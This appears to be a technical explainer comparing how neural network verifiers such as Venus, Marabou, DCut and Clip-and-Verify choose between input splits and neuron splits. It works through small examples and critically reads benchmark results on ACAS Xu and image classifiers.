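### Estimating the effect of a cut from shadow prices

Venus and BaBSB evaluate both halves of every possible cut, so trial cuts take longer as the number of inputs grows. Rubies-Royo and colleagues instead estimate the effect of each cut. They use the shadow prices to work out, layer by layer, how fast every neuron's l and u change as a face of the box moves. The estimated new bound is the old bound plus that rate times the distance the face moves.

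They then score each cut by adding up, over all neurons,

$$L = \sum \max(0, u) \cdot \max(0, -l)$$

with the estimated bounds, and choose the cut with the lowest L. A stable neuron adds nothing to the sum. An unstable one adds |l| times u, which is twice the area of its relaxation triangle, since the triangle has base |l| and height u. The rule therefore picks the cut that should leave the least total area in the relaxations.

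For first-layer neurons the estimates are exact, because the bounds there are linear in the positions of the faces. In the four-neuron example, L takes these values:

| Box | Unstable neurons | L |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 4 | 25.06 |
| Half with $x_1 \ge 0$ | 3 | 9.71 |
| Half with $x_1 \le 0$ | 2 | 5.75 |
| Half with $x_2 \ge 0$ | 4 | 9.86 |
| Half with $x_2 \le 0$ | 4 | 18.26 |

A cut of $x_1$ has the lowest value, so this rule can make the same choice as Venus. It also counts the benefit of cutting $x_2$, which shrinks the relaxations without fixing any neurons. If no available cut fixes a neuron, all dimensions tie under the stability ratio, but L still ranks them. One weakness is that the formula scores only one half of each cut. If it scored the upper half in both dimensions, the two cuts would get almost the same score (9.71 and 9.86), although their lower halves are very different.

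For deeper neurons the estimate is an extrapolation. The second-layer neuron $v = h_4 - h_2$ has a lower bound of −1.5 over the whole box, and the estimate adds 2 for every unit that the right face of $x_1$ moves inwards. Moving that face from 1 to 0 therefore gives an estimate of 0.5. Rebuilding the relaxation gives a bound of 0.2, so the estimate is too high but has the right sign, since $v$ does become active. Evaluating the stored line on the smaller box gave only −1.0.

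Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared their rule with a gradient rule, which computes an upper limit on how steeply the outputs can change with each input, multiplies it by the length of the box in that dimension, and cuts the dimension with the largest product. They object that the limit may be very loose, and that the steepest region may fill only a tiny part of the box. A steep slope also causes no overestimation where the network is linear, since the overestimation comes from the relaxed neurons.

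With a limit of three hours per network and no parallel processing, the shadow-price rule was faster than the gradient rule on eight of the ten ACAS Xu properties. For the property with the intruder straight ahead, it needed 164 boxes instead of 464 and took 36% of the gradient rule's time. For the property that limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, it reduced the number of boxes only from 5,241 to 4,541. For a related property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the highest score, the gradient rule timed out on four of 34 networks and the shadow-price rule on two.

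Both rules timed out on a property that lets both angles take any value. The shadow-price rule did worse than the other rule on one property, using 245 boxes instead of 95 and taking 22% more time. That result comes from a single network. The search also ended when it found a violation, so the order in which it visited boxes may have mattered as much as the choice of cuts.

The 4,541 boxes cover all 45 networks, an average of about 100 each. On the same property, Reluplex made about 1.5 million neuron splits and left four networks unfinished. The advantage of input splits is smaller than it appears from these counts, because Rubies-Royo and colleagues solve up to two linear programs per neuron for each box, which gives much tighter bounds.

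α,β-CROWN takes a simpler approach that doesn't look at individual neurons. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe its two most common rules for input splits. The naive one cuts the longest side. The "smart" one takes the linear lower bound on the output, $a \cdot x + b$, and cuts the input with the largest $|a_i|$ times side length. By the bound formula for first-layer neurons, half of that product is how far the output bound would rise in the better half if the verifier kept the same line. If v were the output, its line $-0.5x_1 + 0.25x_2 - 0.75$ would give scores of 1 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$.

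This rule uses numbers the verifier already has, which saves computation when the verifier processes tens of thousands of boxes at once. It doesn't account for the gain from rebuilding relaxations, and Li and colleagues say it doesn't always improve on the naive rule.

### When Venus stops cutting

Venus gives every box p a score that rewards stable neurons and penalizes depth:

$$\text{score}(p, d) = \frac{\text{ratio}(p) - \text{ratio}(P)}{d^{1/m}}$$

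Here P is the original box, d is the splitting depth, and m is the depth discount, which the user chooses. A larger m weakens the penalty for depth. The depth starts at 1, and the original box always scores 0 because its own ratio cancels out.

After choosing the best dimension, Venus cuts the current box only if the average score of its two halves, which are one level deeper, is higher than the score of the box itself. If the stability ratio of a box is above a threshold, Venus stops cutting that box regardless of the scores.

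In the four-neuron example, the whole box scores 0 and its halves average $0.375/2^{1/m}$. This is positive for any m, so Venus cuts $x_1$. The first cut always passes this test if it stabilizes at least one neuron in either half, so the depth discount affects the decision only from the second cut onward.

Take the left half, where $x_1 \le 0$. Two of its four neurons are stable, so its ratio is 0.5. Cutting $x_1$ again fixes nothing. Cutting $x_2$ at 0 gives ratios of 0.75 and 0.5, with an average of 0.625. The decision then depends on m:

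| m | Score of the left half | Average score after cutting $x_2$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.208 | Stop |
| 4 | 0.420 | 0.475 | Cut |
| 20 | 0.483 | 0.592 | Cut |

The cut-off can override this. With a cut-off of 0.4, Venus stops at once, because the left half already has a ratio of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.7 and m = 20, it cuts $x_2$, then stops on the piece with a ratio of 0.75 and considers further cuts on the other piece.

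The left half has two unstable neurons, so it has at most four activation patterns. Cutting it again is a mistake by this worst-case count, because the two pieces together have 2 + 4 = 6. Venus's measure doesn't account for this because it expresses gains as a share of all neurons, and in a four-neuron network one neuron counts for 25 percentage points.

The rule is more sensible for a network the size of ACAS Xu. Suppose that 60 of the 300 neurons are stable in the original box and 150 are stable in a box after five cuts, at depth 6, a gain of 90. Rearranging the score shows that the rule allows another cut only if it multiplies this gain by more than $(7/6)^{1/m}$. The cut must then stabilize about 0.7 more neurons per half on average for m = 20, and about 3.5 for m = 4. A cut that stabilizes three neurons in each half would raise the score from 0.274 to 0.281 with m = 20, but lower it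 from 0.1917 to 0.1906 with m = 4. In the break-even model, a cut is worthwhile if it stabilizes more than one neuron per half, so in this case m = 20 comes close to the worst-case criterion.

The score has no term for the number of inputs, so the user has to account for it through m. Botoeva and colleagues recommend a high m for networks with few inputs and a low m for networks with many, but a low m may not be enough. If every cut stabilizes the same number of neurons, however small, the accumulated gain grows in proportion to d − 1 and outpaces $d^{1/m}$ for every m of at least 1, so the score keeps rising and never stops the search. An image classifier with 784 inputs comes close to this case, because each cut stabilizes very few neurons but the number hardly declines from one cut to the next. Botoeva and colleagues added the cut-off for cases where the score still allows too much splitting.

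The cut-off probably also determines when Venus stops splitting the input on ACAS Xu. If all 300 neurons were unstable at the start and the proportional law held, nine levels of cuts would bring the ratio of stable neurons above 0.7. Each box would still have about 86 unstable neurons, far more than the break-even model's switching point of about 7. A good solver usually needs far fewer subproblems than the model assumes, so switching earlier makes sense.

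### Handing the boxes to a solver

When Venus stops cutting a box, it turns what is left into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables can take only whole-number values. Stable neurons become plain linear equations. For every unstable neuron with pre-activation z and output h, Venus adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u\,\delta, \quad h \le z - l(1 - \delta)$$

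Setting δ to 0 forces h to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces h to equal z. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities reduce to the triangle relaxation. Gurobi, the solver that Venus uses, starts from this relaxation and then branches on the δ variables. Each branch is a neuron split. The earlier cuts leave fewer δ variables to branch on, and they move l and u closer to zero, which shrinks the triangles of the remaining neurons.

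Some processes cut boxes and others solve the resulting programs, with a queue between them. Once a box reaches the solver, it is never cut again.

During the solver's search, Venus can also look for dependencies, where one neuron's state determines another's. For two neurons in the same layer, it bounds each one's pre-activation where the other's is zero. In the right half of the four-neuron example, neurons 2 and 4 are unstable. Where $z_4 = 0$, $z_2$ is −0.3, and where $z_2 = 0$, $z_4$ is −0.3. Both are negative, so if either neuron is active, the other must be inactive. This removes two of the eight patterns in that half, and in general each dependency removes a quarter of the patterns.

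Looking for dependencies also takes time. On MNIST, Venus did best when it looked for them in about one of every 4,000 to 7,000 callbacks, the points at which the solver can run outside code.

*Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (2021) describes a later verifier that, like Venus, divides the problem before the solver starts so that the solver has fewer undecided neurons in each part. It does this by splitting neurons, chosen by their dependencies, instead of splitting the input as Venus does. Each part then needs fewer integer constraints.

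### What Venus achieved

For ACAS Xu, Botoeva and colleagues set the cut-off to 0.7 and m to 20, and turned dependency analysis off. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they set the cut-off to 0.4 and m to 4, and turned dependency analysis on. The MNIST queries used the two-layer network described earlier, at the same radius of 0.05. The CIFAR-10 queries used a radius of 0.01 and a network with three hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 neurons. The time limit was one hour per query and 24 hours per benchmark.

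The table compares Venus with three other verifiers by the number of queries each one solved. Neurify cuts the input box on ACAS Xu and uses a linear-programming solver to handle uncertain ReLUs on other networks. Marabou follows the Reluplex approach. Like Venus, NSVerify encodes the problem as a mixed-integer program, but it doesn't cut the input.

| Verifier | ACAS Xu (172 queries) | MNIST (100) | CIFAR-10 (100) |
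|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 170 | 100 | 100 |
| Neurify | 167 | 65 | 76 |
| Marabou | 156 | 0 | 0 |
| NSVerify | 6 | 95 | 100 |

Botoeva and colleagues take the gap between Venus and NSVerify on ACAS Xu as evidence for input splitting, but the true gap is probably smaller than 170 to 6. NSVerify's total time is exactly 86,400 seconds, the benchmark's 24-hour limit. Each query was allowed an hour, so about two dozen timeouts would use up that limit. If NSVerify ran the queries one after another, it never reached most of the 172, though it still did badly on those it reached.

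The two verifiers differ in more than splitting. Venus runs several processes in parallel, tightens its bounds with symbolic interval analysis (which carries linear expressions in the inputs through the network), and can add constraints to strengthen the solver's relaxation. Dependency analysis was off, so it can't explain the gap. Input splitting is the most likely main cause, but no run of Venus on ACAS Xu without splitting confirms this.

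The ACAS Xu results also don't show that switching to neuron splits is faster than continuing to cut the input. On the queries that Venus, Marabou and Neurify all solved, Neurify averaged 16.8 seconds and Venus 36.4, though Venus solved three more queries overall.

For MNIST, Botoeva and colleagues tested the parts of Venus separately. "Ideal constraints" in the table below are extra inequalities that tighten the solver's relaxation. The average time covers only images that every variant solved.

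| Variant | Solved | Average time (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic encoding | 98 | 38.2 | 13,555 |
| Basic encoding with input splitting | 98 | 42.6 | 11,410 |
| Ideal constraints | 100 | 36.0 | 6,778 |
| Ideal constraints with input splitting | 100 | 36.8 | 8,278 |
| Dependencies within and between layers | 98 | 25.8 | 9,729 |
| Everything | 100 | 26.5 | 5,953 |

Input splitting alone solved no additional images and increased the average time per image by 12%. Total time fell, but apparently because of a single image. Every variant solved the same 97 images, and the basic encoding solved one more, both with and without splitting. If a timeout counts as a full hour, as seems likely from the other totals, that extra image took about 2,650 seconds without splitting and 80 seconds with it. When Botoeva and colleagues combined splitting with ideal constraints, total time rose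 by 22%.

The ablation has no variant that removes only splitting, so it doesn't show whether splitting helped the full version. Botoeva and colleagues conclude that splitting is not effective for inputs with many dimensions, which agrees with the break-even model.

They also varied the radius on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.2, and Venus was slowest between about 0.05 and 0.07. They explain that at these radii the bounds are already too loose for an easy proof, but many images still have no easily found counterexample. They don't report results for other values of m or the cut-off, so there is no evidence on how much the stability-based rule improves on cutting to a fixed depth.

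### Marabou: an input limit and a clock

Marabou uses a fixed rule to choose between input splits and neuron splits. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a split-and-conquer mode that divides a query into subqueries and gives them to parallel workers. By default, Marabou divides the query by cutting input ranges if the network has at most ten inputs, and by splitting neurons otherwise. Each worker then solves its subquery with neuron splits, so on ACAS Xu Marabou also cuts input ranges first and splits neurons later.

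This rule doesn't depend on the number of unstable neurons. The break-even model would allow cuts on a box with 300 unstable neurons for up to about 208 inputs, but the total work is far beyond any computer well before that point. A limit of ten inputs is therefore reasonable, though Marabou would then also cut a small box with only two or three unstable neurons left.

In an earlier paper, *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) use a time limit to decide when to divide a subquery again. Marabou first divides the query into as many parts as there are processors and gives each part a time budget, in seconds, equal to 10% of the network size. If a worker runs out of time, Marabou divides that part into four and gives each piece 1.5 times the previous budget. On ACAS Xu, it can therefore try neuron splits, run out of time, cut the box further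 and try neuron splits again. Venus never returns to cutting the box after it starts splitting neurons.

The time limit measures difficulty directly, so it accounts for factors that a count of stable neurons misses, such as how close the output bound is to zero. However, the worker discards what it did before a timeout. Wu and colleagues prove that if the property holds and Marabou makes at least as many initial parts as later ones, fewer than a quarter of the solver calls time out when it divides into four. The wasted share of the running time can be higher, because a call that times out uses its whole budget.

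When Marabou splits on neurons, it considers the earliest 5% of unstable neurons and picks the one whose polarity, $(l + u)/(u - l)$, is closest to 0. Polarity is 0 when the interval is centred on zero and close to 1 or −1 when the interval lies almost entirely on one side. In the four-neuron example the polarities are 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0.4, so Marabou would pick neuron 3 if all four were candidates. Splitting a neuron with polarity near 1 or −1 tends to give one easy subproblem and one nearly as hard as the original, which leaves parallel workers unevenly loaded. Wu and colleagues compare two possible splits, one with subproblems that take 10 and 300 seconds and another with subproblems that take 150 and 160. The total is the same, but two workers finish the balanced split in about half the time.

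They tested both ways of dividing a query on three benchmarks, using eight cores and an hour per query, and compared them with Marabou running on a single core without dividing the query. One of the benchmarks, TinyTaxiNet, estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a small camera image. The table gives the number of queries solved.

| Benchmark | Inputs | No division, one core | Input cuts | Neuron splits |
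|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180 queries) | 5 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| TinyTaxiNet (200) | 128 or 2,048 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| MNIST (300) | 784 | 151 | 97 | 203 |

On the two image benchmarks, cutting inputs on eight cores solved fewer queries than leaving them whole on one core. On ACAS Xu, cutting inputs solved only five more queries than neuron splits did.

They also report results for a hybrid that cuts inputs on ACAS Xu and splits neurons on images. They calculated these from the two separate runs and did not run the hybrid itself. It would solve 559 of the 680 queries, compared with 554 for splitting neurons everywhere. The choice of split type mattered here mainly because input cuts performed so poorly on images.

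The same experiments include Neurify, which splits only the input box on ACAS Xu. It proved 133 properties in 1,438 seconds, while Marabou with input cuts proved 130 in 48,954 seconds. However, Neurify found 39 of the 45 violations of false properties, and Marabou found all of them. When bounds are fast to compute and the network has five inputs, a verifier may be able to prove most true properties without switching to neuron splits.

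Wu and colleagues also fix some unstable neurons before any splitting. For each unstable neuron, Marabou assumes the state with the smaller range and runs the solver for a short time, two seconds in the main experiments. If the solver proves that this state is impossible, Marabou fixes the neuron in the other state. This can fix neurons that only appear unstable without an input split, as well as neurons whose change of state can't lead to a violation. The step took extra time on easy queries but helped on hard ones, and limits above eight seconds per neuron took more time than they saved.

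### Verifiers that keep to one kind of split

A branch-and-bound verifier can mix input and neuron splits more freely because, as *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* points out, either kind can be used at each branching step. Recent verifiers tend to choose one kind at the start and keep to it.

For control problems, Li and colleagues describe a fixed sequence of steps in α,β-CROWN. The verifier first searches for a counterexample with gradient steps. If it finds none, it computes bounds once on the whole box, and if those are too loose, it cuts the input until every piece is proved or time runs out. It doesn't switch to neuron splits on difficult boxes. They note that cutting the box makes ReLUs more likely to become stable, but the verifier doesn't use how many are stable to choose its next step. The clipping methods by Zhou and colleagues, also part of α,β-CROWN,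 work with both input splits and neuron splits.

Much recent research is about which neuron to split next and doesn't consider input splits. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes branch and bound only as splitting unstable ReLUs. It covers an earlier method, FSB, which uses a fast score to preselect candidate neurons, then simulates one level of branching on each before choosing one. This is similar to Venus's trial cuts, but applied to neurons.

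*Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose which neuron to split and shows with a small network why the order matters. Splitting one neuron lets the verifier discard a whole branch immediately, while splitting another only adds the constraint $x_1 \le x_2$ or $x_1 \ge x_2$, and the search must continue in both branches.

A limited search found no verifier from 2025 or 2026 that switches from input splits to neuron splits partway through a run, though one may well exist. A plausible reason is that verifiers usually recompute all the bounds after an input split but, on large networks, keep the old intermediate bounds after a neuron split. A verifier that mixed the two would have to maintain both routines and run thousands of subproblems of different kinds together on a GPU.

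## Turning a neuron split into a smaller input region

On large networks, verifiers usually keep their old intermediate bounds after a neuron split, so the split fixes one neuron without tightening the bounds of the others. But a neuron split also restricts the inputs. If a first-layer neuron with pre-activation $a \cdot x + b$ is fixed as inactive, only the inputs with $a \cdot x + b \le 0$ remain. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes how each first-layer neuron defines a hyperplane that divides the input space into two half-spaces, so fixing several neurons leaves the intersection of their half-spaces. A verifier that uses this smaller region can tighten the bounds of other neurons and sometimes fix them without another split.

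The smaller region is rarely a box, but fast bound propagation needs one. One recent method, DCut, changes the coordinates so that the neuron's boundary becomes a side of a new box. Clip-and-Verify keeps the original coordinates and either shrinks the box or adds the split constraint to the bound formula.

### Constraints from deeper neurons

From the second layer on, the verifier has only linear lower and upper bounds on a neuron's pre-activation value z in terms of the network's inputs, not the neuron's exact boundary. These bounds still constrain the inputs. If a branch assumes z ≤ 0, the lower bound must also be at most 0 there, and if it assumes z ≥ 0, the upper bound must be at least 0.

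The second-layer neuron $v = h_4 - h_2$ from the earlier example shows how much this can recover. Let the verifier use lower lines for neurons 2 and 4 that run parallel to their upper lines. This gives

$$-1.9x_1 + 0.95x_2 + 0.09 \;\le\; v \;\le\; -1.9x_1 + 0.95x_2 + 2.475$$

If v < 0, the left side must be negative, so $2x_1 - x_2$ must be above about 0.095. This tightens the bounds of $z_2 = (2x_1 - x_2) - 1.5$ from [−4.5, 1.5] to about [−1.41, 1.5], and those of $z_4 = 1.2 - (2x_1 - x_2)$ from [−1.8, 4.2] to about [−1.8, 1.11]. The constraint cuts the sum of the two neurons' relaxation gaps from 2.39 to 1.41, but it doesn't prove that neuron 2 is active or that neuron 4 is inactive, although both are true when v < 0.

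The lower line used earlier, $-0.5x_1 + 0.25x_2 - 0.75$, gave the best possible bound on v, −1.5, but it is useless as a constraint because it is never positive on the box and so excludes no inputs. The parallel line gives a worse bound on v (−2.76) but a much better constraint.

### DCut: cutting along a neuron's own line

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, present DCut, which divides the input region along the lines of an undecided neuron instead of along an input dimension. It makes up to three subproblems:

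- where the lower line is at least 0, the neuron is certainly active
- where the upper line is at most 0, it is certainly inactive
- where the lower line is below 0 and the upper line above 0, it stays undecided

For v, the active piece covers about 52% of the square and the inactive piece about 1%, a small triangle in one corner. The remaining 47% is a diagonal strip where v's phase is still undecided. For a first-layer neuron, the strip's two boundary lines coincide, so two subproblems are enough.

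Each piece has a slanted side, so DCut describes the piece in new coordinates. The first new coordinate is proportional to the neuron's line, which turns the slanted side into a simple limit on that coordinate. A linear-programming solver checks that the piece isn't empty and finds the range of each new coordinate. The linear programs stay small because they contain only the inputs and the constraints from earlier cuts, not the network.

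DCut then adds the change of coordinates in front of the network as an extra linear layer and runs ordinary bound propagation. It runs another pass in the original coordinates, and in both passes it keeps the tightest bounds found so far for every neuron. If the output bounds still allow a violation, DCut tests a point in the piece, then uses a score based on bounds and weights to pick another undecided neuron. Hjort and Rezine prove that the method never declares an unsafe network safe, provided the propagation and the cuts are sound. They don't guarantee that it finishes, because the undecided piece can keep recurring.

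### max(x, y) after one split

Hjort and Rezine illustrate the method with a network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y, both between 0 and 1. One neuron receives x, the other receives y − x, and the network outputs the sum of their ReLU outputs. If y is larger, the sum is x + (y − x) = y. Otherwise the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is x. The task is to prove that the network's output never exceeds 1.

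Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. The linear relaxation gives 1.5, because the neuron with y − x is undecided. Cutting the box along the axes lowers the bound but never brings it to 1. Take the piece that contains the corner (1, 1), with length p in the x direction and q in the y direction. On that piece y − x ranges from −q to p, and the bound on the output is

$$1 + \frac{pq}{p + q}$$

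If the verifier halves x ten times and leaves y whole, the bound on this piece is still about 1.001. Unlike the earlier diagonal neuron, this property has no margin, so no number of halvings is enough to prove it.

DCut splits on the sign of y − x instead, using the coordinates $x' = (y - x)/\sqrt{2}$ and $y' = (x + y)/\sqrt{2}$. In the active subproblem, the solver finds x' between 0 and $\sqrt{2}/2$ and y' between 0 and $\sqrt{2}$. Both neurons are now active and the output is y, but the bound is still 1.5 because the rotated box has twice the area of the triangle it encloses, and y equals 1.5 at one of its corners. Only the pass in the original coordinates, with both neurons recorded as active, gives y ≤ 1. The inactive subproblem gives x ≤ 1 in the same way, so one split completes the proof.

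The recorded state of the neuron completes this proof, not the rotated box. Any verifier that splits on this neuron would succeed just as quickly, since the output is y in one branch and x in the other, and neither exceeds 1. The example is therefore a good argument against relying on axis-parallel cuts alone, but it doesn't show an advantage over ordinary neuron splits. DCut may have an advantage over them in larger networks, where the smaller region can also fix the states of other neurons.

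### Fewer subproblems but more time on ACAS Xu

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that cuts one input dimension at a time. The table gives the share of ACAS Xu instances (pairs of a property and a network) on which DCut did better. Hjort and Rezine report execution times only for all properties together.

| DCut compared with ReluVal | Distant, slow intruder (44 instances) | Intruder straight ahead (39) | All properties |
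|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer subproblems | 86.36% | 100% | 93.53% |
| Lower average depth of proved subproblems | 22.72% | 87.17% | 45.82% |
| Shorter execution time | | | 11.58% |

On some instances, DCut proved far fewer subproblems than ReluVal. It proved 17,532 against ReluVal's 621,592 on one with a distant intruder, and 64 against 33,000 on one with the intruder straight ahead. But the subproblems DCut proved were often deeper on average than ReluVal's. Hjort and Rezine suggest that this is either because DCut settles the easy regions early, leaving mostly hard ones, or because their rule for choosing neurons makes poor progress.

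DCut was usually slower because it solves linear programs. ReluVal needs only additions and multiplications to bound a box, while DCut calls Gurobi for each new region and propagates bounds twice. Most instances also left little time to save, since DCut finished 90.62% of the instances in under ten seconds, averaging 0.69 seconds on those. The longest took 145.65 seconds.

The hyperplane cuts may not fully explain the smaller searches. DCut also uses the linear relaxation from Neurify and keeps bounds from earlier passes, so ReluVal with those two additions would have been a cleaner baseline. Hjort and Rezine suspect that hyperplane cuts help most when a property depends on strong correlations between some inputs, but they haven't tested this.

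### Shrinking the box: relaxed clipping

Clip-and-Verify avoids linear-programming solvers. Its simpler form, relaxed clipping, replaces the remaining region with the smallest ordinary box that contains it. Suppose a branch requires $a \cdot x + b \le 0$ and $a_i$ is positive. Input i has the most room when every other term is as small as possible, so

$$x_i \le \frac{-b - \sum_{j \ne i} \left( a_j m_j - |a_j| e_j \right)}{a_i}$$

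where $m_j$ is the midpoint and $e_j$ the half-width of input j. If this is below the old upper limit, it becomes the new one. If $a_i$ is negative, the same expression gives a lower limit. Zhou and colleagues prove that for one constraint no smaller box would contain all the remaining inputs.

The sum in the formula is the one used for the neuron's lower bound l, without the term for input i. The remaining range of input i therefore has length $|l|/|a_i|$, or its old length $2e_i$ if that is shorter. In the active branch, the length is $u/|a_i|$, again capped at $2e_i$.

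Splitting input i at its midpoint makes a first-layer neuron active throughout one half if $|a_i|e_i$ is at least $|l|$. Under exactly the same condition, constraining the neuron to be inactive removes at least half of input i's range, because every input that makes the neuron inactive must lie in the other half.

In the four-neuron example, making $z_1$ inactive requires $2x_1 + x_2 + 1.5 \le 0$. The lower bound of $z_1$ is −1.5, so the range of $x_1$ shrinks to a width of 1.5/2 = 0.75 and that of $x_2$ to a width of 1.5. The box becomes [−1, −0.25] by [−1, 0.5], which is 28% of the original area.

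| Neuron | Whole box | Clipped box, $z_1$ inactive |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | [−1.5, 4.5] | fixed by the split |
| $z_2$ | [−4.5, 1.5] | [−4, −1], inactive |
| $z_3$ | [−2, 2] | [−1.5, 0.75] |
| $z_4$ | [−1.8, 4.2] | [0.7, 3.7], active |

One neuron split settles three neurons in this branch. In the other branch, where $z_1$ is active, the upper bound of 4.5 is too large for clipping to shrink the range of either input, and three neurons stay undecided. The two branches have 2 + 8 = 10 patterns, compared with 16 without clipping and 12 after the best input cut.

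Relaxed clipping has less effect when there are many inputs. If n inputs contribute equally to a first-layer neuron, the inactive branch shrinks the box only if |l| is less than 1/n of the width of the neuron's interval, which is 20% for five inputs but 0.13% for 784. Convolutional neurons in early layers do better because each one depends on only a few pixels. Zhou and colleagues also warn that relaxed clipping can become less effective in very high-dimensional input spaces.

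After shrinking the box, the verifier re-evaluates every stored line on it. In the earlier timing example from Zhou and colleagues, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for full propagation. Full propagation would therefore have to avoid about 33 subproblems to make up for the extra time, which is roughly a complete search tree with four levels of splits. It can still be the better choice near the top of a search, where one tighter relaxation may avoid a much larger tree.

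### Using the constraint exactly: complete clipping

When $z_3 = x_1 - x_2$ is inactive, the remaining inputs form the triangle where $x_1 \le x_2$. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ still take every value from −1 to 1 in this triangle, so the smallest box containing it is the original square, which relaxed clipping leaves unchanged.

Complete clipping keeps the triangle. Suppose the verifier wants a lower bound on $a \cdot x + b$ in a branch where $g \cdot x + r \le 0$. For any multiplier β ≥ 0, adding $\beta(g \cdot x + r)$ can only lower the function within the branch. The minimum of the sum over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound, and the box formula gives it directly. The verifier then looks for the best β:

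$$\max_{\beta \ge 0} \; (a + \beta g) \cdot m \; - \sum_j |a_j + \beta g_j|\, e_j + b + \beta r$$

In the branch $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, the expression for $z_4 = -2x_1 + x_2 + 1.2$ is $1.2 - |\beta - 2| - |1 - \beta|$.

| β | Lower bound on $z_4$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −1.8 |

At β = 0 the constraint has no effect and the bound is unchanged. For β between 1 and 2 the bound is 0.2, so neuron 4 is active. The same calculation shows that neuron 2 is inactive, which leaves only $z_1$ unstable, although the input box hasn't changed.

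The expression is piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints where some $a_j + \beta g_j$ is 0, and its maximum is at β = 0 or at a breakpoint. The verifier sorts the breakpoints and finds the one where the slope stops being positive. Zhou and colleagues show that this is the same procedure as filling a knapsack with divisible goods in order of value per unit of weight. Beta-CROWN also uses multipliers for split constraints, but it adjusts them by gradient steps, in practice mainly for the output bound. Complete clipping finds the best multiplier for a single constraint directly, and does so for individual neurons inside the network.

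It also detects the kind of dependency Venus looks for, such as the one between neurons 2 and 4. Relaxed clipping misses that dependency because it leaves the upper bound of $z_4$ at 1.2 when $z_2$ is active. If a branch's constraints contradict each other, the verifier may be able to discard the branch as empty without computing an output bound.

With several constraints, the method improves one multiplier at a time in a single pass. The bounds stay valid but may not be the best possible. The loss of tightness seems small in practice. On one hard ACAS Xu instance, complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round with a mean error of 0.00085, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds with a mean error of 0.0007. *Fit-LRP* (2026) proposes an exact calculation for several constraints, applied to the network's final bound.

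### Results with input splits

An input split produces two boxes, so it adds no slanted constraint, but clipping can still use the linear lower bound on the output. Li and colleagues note that verifiers would otherwise discard such constraints. For example, if the output is at least $2x_1 + x_2 + 1.5$, the minimum of this bound on the square is −1.5, which is too low to prove the property. The property already holds wherever the bound is positive, so only the triangle where it is negative still needs checking. Relaxed clipping then shrinks the square to the same small box as when $z_1$ is inactive.

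The order of the steps affects how much area remains. Clipping the square and then halving $x_2$ leaves two boxes with a total area of 1.125. Halving $x_2$ first and then clipping each half reduces the total to 0.875, because each box is fitted to its own part of the triangle. Zhou and colleagues call this change reordering. They tested it on three benchmarks: lsnc (stability of neural controllers), ACAS Xu, and nn4sys (networks that replace parts of computer systems). The complete version also includes relaxed clipping.

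| Benchmark | Measure | No clipping | Relaxed | Relaxed with reordering | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | Subproblems (millions) | 142.3 | 92.4 | 66.4 | 5.3 |
| lsnc | Time (s) | 115 | 99 | 98 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | Subproblems (millions) | 7.15 | 3.12 | 2.56 | 1.53 |
| ACAS Xu | Time (s) | 281 | 151 | 150 | 169 |
| nn4sys | Subproblems (millions) | 4.44 | 2.69 | 2.30 | 2.14 |
| nn4sys | Time (s) | 1,581 | 1,194 | 1,166 | 2,846 |

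Complete clipping always needed the fewest subproblems, but each one took longer on average, so it was the fastest version only on lsnc. On lsnc, it reduced the number of subproblems about 27-fold while each one took about 20 times as long, so the whole search took 27% less time. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems, but each one took nearly four times as long.

The ACAS Xu time without clipping probably makes the gain from clipping look larger than it is. The table by Zhou and colleagues attributes that time to the 2024 competition report, while their own times for individual instances total about 160 seconds. Every version takes about a second on most instances. One hard instance accounts for 5.5 million of the 7.15 million subproblems, and complete clipping reduced its subproblems to about 112,000 and its time from 19.2 to 3.6 seconds. On another instance, the version without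 clipping timed out, while complete clipping finished in 6.9 seconds.

Complete clipping has a clearer benefit on harder control problems. The 22-hour quadrotor proof mentioned earlier used it. With relaxed clipping alone, the same property took 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems to prove. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, taking 29 hours.

### Results with neuron splits

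For image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues split neurons and use the resulting constraints for clipping. The table compares Beta-CROWN with and without clipping. The averages cover the instances each version proved.

| Benchmark | Proved, without and with | Average subproblems, without and with | Average time (s), without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 45.5%, 45.5% | 12,621, 1,037 | 5.26, 1.35 |
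| CIFAR-100 | 59.5%, 63.0% | 1,536, 153 | 8.15, 6.59 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5%, 70.0% | 831, 188 | 8.65, 9.48 |
| oval22 | 66.7%, 73.3% | 30,950, 20,191 | 29.39, 28.15 |

The CIFAR-10 row is the easiest to interpret because both versions proved the same share of images. On CIFAR-10, clipping cut the average number of subproblems by 92% and the time by 74%. In the other rows, the version with clipping proved additional instances, which were probably harder, so the averages may understate the benefit of clipping.

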